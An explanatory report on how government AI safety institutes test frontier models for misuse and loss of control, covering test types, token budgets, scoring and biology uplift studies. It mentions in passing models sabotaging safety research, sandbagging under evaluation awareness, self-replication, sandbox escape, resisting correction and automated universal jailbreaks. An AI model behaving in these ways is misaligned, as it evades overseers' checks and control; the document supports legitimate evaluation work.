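# How government AI safety institutes test frontier models for misuse and loss of control, and how independent they are

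## What are government AI safety institutes, and what do they test for?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell. Staff at an institute might test whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, whether it can break into a computer network without human guidance, or whether it works against the people running it. The companies run such tests themselves, but several governments wanted information about the risks that did not come only from them, and from 2023 onwards they began hiring people to gather it.

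Most published tests of named frontier models come from two of these bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre best known as CAISI. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory.

### How the institutes began, and their changes of name

The British institute opened on 2 November 2023, in the week of an international summit on AI safety. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers presented it as the first of its kind in the world. It grew out of a small government team, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, and kept that team's chair, Ian Hogarth. According to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*, its first remit covered risks ranging from social harms, bias and misinformation to humans losing control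 of the technology. The institute was to look for these risks before a developer released its model, a practice called pre-deployment testing, and had begun doing so by February 2024.

A year later the government narrowed the remit. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister told a parliamentary committee that the institute would work on serious risks with a bearing on security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI kept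 loss of control on its agenda, and in March 2025 it set out an approach to technical work on both that risk and misuse.

The US counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after its 2023 executive order on AI. NIST described the institute's job as advancing the science of AI safety. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The name changed again because of an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST had retitled its main page on the subject by the next day, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

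The new name can mislead because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, while the order uses it for whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The centre's work continued under the new name. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the task list that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in 2025. The opening items in SSTI's copy match the current ones almost word for word, with "SI" now in place of "AI".

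The current list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes the centre industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. The centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control. CAISI also compares US systems with those of adversaries, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. These tasks have no close parallel in AISI's short mission statement, which is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways of reducing them.

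### Testers without a veto

Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. AISI cannot demand data from developers or keep a model off the market, as a medicines regulator can with a drug. When AISI launched, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, noted that the institute would not make government policy either. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes "voluntary agreements" with developers but no power to license, delay or forbid a release. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, their own government and sometimes the public, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

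Both bodies therefore depend on what companies choose to show them. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI a voluntary collaboration. Google DeepMind agreed to work with AISI when the institute launched and expanded the arrangement in December 2025. AISI added a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 that cover testing before and after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run or alter. An institute can test these models after release without anyone's permission. CAISI has assessed several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

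DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that, around the time of the 2026 agreements, the White House was considering an executive order that would have required models to gain approval before deployment. President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with the private sector on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A NIST page from several months after the order still describes CAISI's remit as resting on voluntary agreements.

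The institutes' position in government also depends on executive decisions. AISI is a unit inside a government department, and a prime minister can move it. On 22 July 2026, the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. In the United States, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, written before the change to CAISI, described the institute's place in NIST as temporary and urged the administration to work with Congress to continue the institute's work.

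### The American task force and the international network

NIST has long experience of measurement, but much of the government's knowledge of weapons sits elsewhere. On 20 November 2024 the US institute therefore formed a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it chairs. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members are:

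- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Defense, with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency

TRAINS members contribute specialists and equipment, develop new test methods together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. They cover nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, in addition to CAISI's usual three subjects. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. DeepLearning.AI's article describes TRAINS as a rapid-response group that will itself evaluate models that companies submit before release.

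Countries cooperate through a network that the United States convened in San Francisco in the same month, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American members had already dropped from their own names.

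The network mainly works on method. Members have run joint testing exercises, including one in July 2025 on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, how to make results comparable and how to bring out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Three members published papers alongside it:

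- Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI product instead of the bare model.
- Canada's, which confusingly shares the initials CAISI, argued for openness about methods while withholding hazardous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards.
- France's advised evaluators with little time or money to settle first which decision a result would inform.

Japan and South Korea each have an institute inside a state technology or research agency. Australia's institute is newer, and in May 2026 it agreed with AISI to share research findings. Unlike the institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces a law. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information and access from developers and, as a last resort, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. China is outside the network. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research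 institutions formed in February 2025.

### Four questions a test can answer

No single test can determine whether a model is safe, so the institutes ask narrower questions. A model can do well on one and poorly on another.

Capability is what a model can do when testers try to get the best out of it. In April 2026, for example, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, and then on longer simulated attacks with many steps. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but not whether it would use that ability unprompted or whether an ordinary customer could access it.

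Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. To test it, evaluators give the model a legitimate task in a situation where it could misbehave, and watch what it does. AISI has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research this way. The result is a rate of misbehaviour under particular conditions, and it may be different under others.

Safeguard tests examine the measures that limit what users can get a model to do: the refusals developers train into it, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the checks on who holds an account. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help its safeguards should block. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Open-weight models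 are easier to attack because anyone who downloads one can try to train the refusals out of it.

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with the model than with other tools, such as the internet alone. Dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications, like much of biology. Measuring uplift takes human participants and a comparison group. Suppose 20 of 100 people complete a task with a search engine, and 35 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 35 people in each group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, even if the model's answers looked expert. Methods are still unsettled, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

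### Misuse and loss of control

The institutes worry about two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a criminal writing fraudulent messages or a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen. In a loss of control, AI systems acting outside human control cause harm that nobody intended, and people cannot readily regain control.

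Misuse and loss of control call for different tests. Misuse causes harm only if the model has the relevant ability, its safeguards fail, and it lets the person do more than they could have done without it. Evidence against any of these conditions reduces the concern. Loss of control depends on both capability and propensity. A model that would resist correction poses little danger if it cannot manage a simple task on its own, and a highly capable model is much less worrying than one would judge from its test scores if it reliably does as its operators ask. Refusals and account checks offer little protection against loss of control because there is no malicious customer to turn away, so developers have to limit what the system can access and use people or software to monitor it.

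Some capability tests exist mainly because of concern about loss of control. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, measures abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers without help. Its SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of the sealed computing environments where developers and testers run them. Hacking ability is relevant to both misuse and loss of control, because a criminal could direct a model to hack and a model could also hack on its own.

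Some cases don't fit neatly into either group. If a user gives an agent a harmless errand and the agent attacks a stranger's computer to finish it, this is not misuse, because no person intended the attack. It is also not loss of control if the operators can shut the agent down within minutes, but it would be if they could not stop it. If a user tells an agent to spread itself across the internet and then cannot recall it, misuse has turned into loss of control.

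### An early example: the joint tests of 2024

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. *Updates on AISI's work* lists two joint pre-deployment tests that followed, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 under 18 December 2024. The institutes tested both models on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. This work focused mainly on capability. Tests of propensity came later and now appear regularly among AISI's publications.

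The testing was "pre-deployment" because the institutes had access to the models before release, but the public reports came out afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the joint report on it, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, about two weeks before the report on that model. The two institutes have both changed their names but still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

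## How is a government evaluation carried out?

Testers do much of the work on an evaluation before they have the model. Developers may give an institute only days with an unreleased system, so its staff design the tasks and scoring, and even draft the report, beforehand. The fullest public account of the process is UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. AISI has since changed some of its practice, especially how much computing it lets a model use, but the main steps are still recognisable in the reports that it and CAISI published in 2026.

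### Choosing a threat scenario

Testers start with a risk model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and to what target. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a person without technical expertise who uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

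Testers design the rest of the test around the scenario. If the attacker is a novice, AISI wants the prompts to reflect a novice's limited experience, and may take them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. If the attacker is a well-funded team, testers try harder to draw out the model's abilities, because the team would do the same. AISI also found that model performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others.

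Nobody can safely test whether a model would help disable a power station, so testers use proxy tasks, harmless exercises that call for similar skills. For the novice scenario, Goemans and colleagues propose two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. Experts or trials with human participants then have to establish that people and models who do well at the exercises would also do well at a real attack.

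Before the model arrives, AISI staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the general form of the conclusions, and research directors and outside advisers review the plan. Staff leave only the final prompts and tool settings until they can try the model. Planning the evaluation in advance this way, called preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to change the analysis to suit the results.

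### What each kind of access allows a tester to conclude

In 2024 AISI said it needed developers to provide the version of the model they planned to release, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). It also wanted to talk to the developers' own testers and see their results.

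Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three kinds. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its internal activity, and allows further training. In practice, the conclusions available to a tester depend on both the kind of access and the version of the model:

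| Access | What testers can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public version only | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do | Whether refusals hide an ability; any warning comes after release |
| Early version, safeguards on | Whether the planned safeguards stop the attacks that testers try | What the model could do without them, and whether the released version will differ |
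| Black-box, with safeguards off or a helpful-only version | Roughly how capable the model is when it cooperates | Whether better prompts or further training would bring out more |
| Grey-box | Much the same, with less random error | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| White-box, with fine-tuning | Whether training on the task brings out a hidden ability | Whether an attacker with better training data could go further |

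Testers can have white-box access to any open-weight model. Users can remove such a model's refusals, so testing those refusals measures only how hard the model is to misuse through prompts.

Evaluators sometimes turn off only some of a model's safeguards when they measure its capability. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers disabled the system-level safeguards of leading US models, such as filters around the model, but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. A model could still decline a task it was able to do and lose the point, so the scores may be a little low. When CAISI tested safeguards, it used the versions of the models available to the public.

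Short testing periods also limit what evaluators can conclude. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's 2024 estimates, that is enough only for the lightest of its three tiers of testing, a set of automated tests that runs for a few days. The second tier, manual work on prompts and attacks with some help from specialists, takes one to two weeks. The third, full expert testing that sometimes includes human trials, can take several weeks. AISI planned to run the slower tests when the quick ones gave worrying results. That works only if the quick tests rarely miss a dangerous ability, which AISI listed as an open question.

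Developers worry about leaks of their designs, so AISI restricts each exercise to a named group of staff and uses code names for the companies. AISI also wants guarantees that developers will not log its test questions.

### Elicitation, baselines and scoring

Automated question sets and agent tasks cover the widest range of topics. Specialists also test the model themselves. They may work through the steps of a particular crime with it, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, take longer and cover fewer topics.

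Evaluators seldom get a model's best performance on the first attempt, so they use elicitation, which includes rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, fine-tuning and adding scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it check its work and retry). Small changes can affect the scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, that set the format of the answers. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI had first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly.

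Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. AISI uses separate tasks for each. In 2024 it wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much of a model's capability as a motivated attacker might.

Testers also need a baseline, because a score alone doesn't show how useful a model is. A model that solves 40% of a set of tasks may be more or less useful than a search engine. AISI compares models with human experts, non-experts or other models, depending on the scenario. For human baselines, it has to decide whether participants may use the internet, how long they get and whether to give them a reason to try hard.

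Scoring is simple for a capture-the-flag challenge, because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. For written answers, AISI uses another language model as the grader, gives it a marking guide from specialists, and compares its marks with those of human experts. Long tasks often carry partial credit, so that testers can measure a model's progress even when it doesn't finish. The longest task in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

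### Why token budgets matter

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, so a model that fails a task may have been unable to do it or may only have run out of tokens.

For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed the agent 1,000 steps. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The samples were large enough to show this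 effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

AISI researchers then tested models on tasks other than hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. They ran every task ten times per model and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. They also used AISI's results from two cyber tests, which had limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

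The benefit varied by benchmark. Exceeding the budget usual in published tests added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. It added 1.3 points or less on two software benchmarks, where published tests already use large budgets, and almost nothing on a medical benchmark. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

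Feedback explains part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points when they were not told. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, so a generous budget with feedback is a fair test of hacking. It is less clear that the results apply to advice on laboratory problems, where the user may not find out for days whether the advice worked.

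Token budgets also change estimates of progress. UK AISI calculates a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. When UK AISI described this set of tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably extends a fitted curve beyond anything the models attempted.

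Large token budgets cost less than one might expect. AISI's average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a study of how success builds up as agents use more tokens, used five runs on each of 107 tasks at that limit for a full evaluation, which would cost a little over $5,000 per model at $10 a run. Twenty runs of 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, but the researchers could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives reliable results.

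CAISI usually sets tighter limits. On its capture-the-flag tasks, it gave agents 1 million "weighted" tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 25%, and text it rereads counts at 2%, so the limit allows at most 50 million ordinary tokens and usually far fewer. CAISI's scores are therefore good for comparing models under equal conditions, but AISI's results suggest that they may understate what the models could do with more tokens.

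### Reading the transcripts

A success rate does not explain why a model failed. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts, which record what agents wrote and did during tests. It found refusals and faults in the use of tools, as well as genuine failures to solve the task. If a tool breaks and the testers count the result as inability, they underestimate the model. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which inflates a model's score.

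These records can run to dozens of pages each, and bigger token budgets make them longer. In October 2026 UK AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps testers follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record.

### How CAISI turns many tasks into one score

CAISI runs models on many benchmarks and combines the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) compares AI models to students and tasks to exam questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. A model gets a higher ability estimate for the same success rate if its tasks were harder, so CAISI can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

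The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI then stretches the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

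Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of success. A model with 200 more points has odds of about 3.2 to 1 (the square root of ten), or about a 76% chance. On a harder task, where the first model has only a 10% chance, a model with 400 more points has about a 53% chance.

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

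The overall score assumes a single kind of ability, but real models are better at some subjects than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored only 32% on capture-the-flag tasks, against 46% for Opus 4.6. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. The overall score also gives equal weight to five subjects, so mathematics counts for as much as hacking. CAISI's separate cyber score is a better guide to security risk, though it can be based on little data. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber score from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the score's margin of error was wider than those of the other models.

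The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. V4 Pro was about as good as US models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI included private tasks and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It found V4 Pro closer to a model released eight months earlier.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on it until 31 March. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. The guide covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's July guide (NAAIMES, 2026) refers testers to the NIST draft, among other documents, for problems particular to agents,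 such as the design of scaffolding.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University criticised the draft's emphasis on accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. An agent with a 70% success rate might always fail the same tasks, which its users could plan around, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. Rewording a request could also make an agent fail. The draft lets testers adjust the number of runs to balance cost against uncertainty, but the researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also wanted testers to vary the wording of tasks, report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and release transcripts so that others could check for unsafe behaviour.

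Most of this concerns people who want to rely on an agent. An attacker may not need reliability, because someone who can try ten times needs only one success. Repeated runs are still essential in misuse testing. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is about one in ten, a single run would have had about a 90% chance of failing to show that the model can succeed at all.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as the final report AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions from which the test is a sample. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample might have been easier or harder,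 so one model can be clearly better than another on a test without being clearly better in general.

The main technique in NIST's *New Report*, the generalized linear mixed model, separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on problems asking whether arguments were logically valid. They answered each table problem more consistently from run to run than each logic problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. The technique provides part of what the Princeton researchers wanted, though it requires more assumptions about the data than a simple average does. It also cannot show whether a benchmark resembles a real attack, which testers have to establish separately.

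### From results to a judgement

AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while there is still time to strengthen safeguards. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings also inform its dealings with national security partners and other countries. When testing began, techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only selected results.

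Whoever receives the results has to judge the risk from a score. For this purpose, AISI has promoted the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

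Goemans and colleagues set it out in full for cyberattacks. In the novice scenario, it depends on five claims:

1. Testers have chosen the easiest harmful uses, so a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. The proxy tasks are a good guide to finding and exploiting weaknesses in real infrastructure.
3. The pass mark is in the right place. Here it is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one level above the novice.
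4. With the model's help, the novice stays below that mark.
5. The testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the imagined attacker could.

If all five hold, the model adds little to the danger from known kinds of attack in that scenario. Tests cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch how people use the model after release and be ready to withdraw it.

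The paper also lists "defeaters", facts that would break the argument. The evaluators might choose tasks that the model does badly, perhaps under commercial pressure to release it. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of scenarios could have gaps. A hostile state may have better data for fine-tuning than the testers do. A model could also deliberately underperform (sandbagging). The paper describes this as very unlikely for the models of 2024, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has since made it a more practical concern. A developer also has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product, and cannot recall an open-weight model.

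UK AISI's later work casts doubt on two of the claims. The token studies weaken the fifth claim, because a model can look incapable when it has only run out of tokens. The first claim assumes that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail harder ones, but progress is uneven. UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

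The argument also gets weaker as models improve. In August 2024, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* stated that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, and that capability tests were therefore enough. By March 2026, UK AISI reported that the best models frequently completed apprentice-level cyber tasks. Goemans and colleagues had set their pass mark at that level, so the developers of those models can hardly use this version of the argument for cyber risk now. They must instead argue that their safeguards would stop an attacker, which requires different evidence.

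A model that does well on a proxy task may still be unable to carry out a real attack. For example, The Last Ones has no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. Kimi K3 completed it once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, if someone directed it to and had already given it a way in.

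## Do AI models make biological and chemical misuse easier?

Testers also use harmless proxy tasks to study biological and chemical misuse. Written exam questions provide the weakest evidence. Tasks that ask a model for advice on failed experiments or for full written instructions are closer to what an attacker would need, and studies in which beginners do real laboratory work are the closest of these to a real attack.

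By late 2025, the best models outscored scientists with PhDs on written tests and helped non-experts write workable laboratory instructions. The evidence that models help people carry out laboratory work is much weaker. In a trial published in February 2026, the largest public one at the time, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the work than beginners with only the internet. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. It also used models from mid-2025.

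Even a clear success in a laboratory study would fall well short of an attack. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment and turn a laboratory product into something that could hurt people, all without being noticed.

### Exam questions and troubleshooting

The main government source is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote two private sets of open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. The questions cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Keeping them private makes it less likely that the answers were in the models' training data.

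The questions are hard enough that people with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models' biology scores were about 40% lower than the experts' in relative terms. Models first overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, or about 61% of the available marks. Models were improving quickly in chemistry too, though their lead there was smaller.

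A high score shows that a model has specialist knowledge and can apply it to a well-posed question, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Troubleshooting questions are a little closer to real use, because experiments often fail and beginners usually depend on experienced colleagues to find out why. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that AISI tested did so. The best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or roughly 83% against 44% in biology. The report's summary describes them as "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting support, but the figure compares scores on a written test that other language models graded, not how often experiments succeed.

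AISI also wrote questions with photographs like those a beginner might take at the lab bench and send to a model for advice. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the test's three tasks, and models first outscored them in mid-2025. Interpreting photographs matters because a beginner often cannot describe a problem well enough in words to get useful advice.

Models did less well when a task had many parts that depended on each other. When AISI gave them web search and biology software and asked them to design a piece of DNA, they could find the information they needed in online databases but struggled to complete the design. AISI still thought this kind of help might cut the work from weeks to days.

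Less evidence is available on chemistry. AISI's question sets cover it, but the controlled studies with human participants described below are all about biology.

### How an uplift study works

Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only other tools, usually the internet. Suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps people who have never baked make sourdough. They recruit 200 of them and split them into two groups at random, so that the groups are likely to be similar in skill and patience. Everyone gets the same kitchen, two weeks and internet access, but only one group can also use the model. A baker who doesn't know who made which loaf judges whether each one rose properly.

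Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 45 of 100 succeed with the model as well. Researchers can report this result in three ways:

- The success rate rose by 15 percentage points.
- People with the model were 1.5 times as likely to succeed (45 divided by 30).
- Their odds of success were 1.9 times as high, up from 30/70, or 0.43, to 45/55, or 0.82.

The last figure is an odds ratio, which readers often confuse with the ratio of the success rates. When a model helps, the odds ratio is always the larger of the two, and the difference grows as success becomes more common.

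The result also depends on which outcome a study measures. If the baker judged written recipes instead of loaves, the model would probably look more useful, because language models are best at writing. A hard task can also hide an effect. If only 5% of people succeeded without the model and it doubled their chances to 10%, a study with 100 people in each group would probably miss the improvement, because a difference of five people could easily be luck.

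### Writing laboratory instructions

AISI asked models to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for dual-use biology procedures. Language models graded the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. AISI checked the scale by testing selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols for these tasks in late 2024. They can write in seconds a protocol that takes an expert several hours, and adjust it to the reader's level of knowledge.

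AISI then tested whether this helped people without a scientific background. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a sensitive virology task, compared with a group that had only the internet. AISI reports a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 2.8 to 7.9, and even the lower end is a substantial improvement.

The 4.7 figure is an odds ratio, so it does not mean that people with AI were almost five times likelier to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply about 54% with AI, or 2.7 times as many. If half the internet group had succeeded, it would imply about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. The report does not give either group's success rate or the number of participants, so readers cannot work out the actual difference.

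A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), comes from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It gave 57 beginners in biology computer-based problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. The study's headline describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this too is an odds ratio, and their success rate was about 3.4 times as high as with the internet alone.

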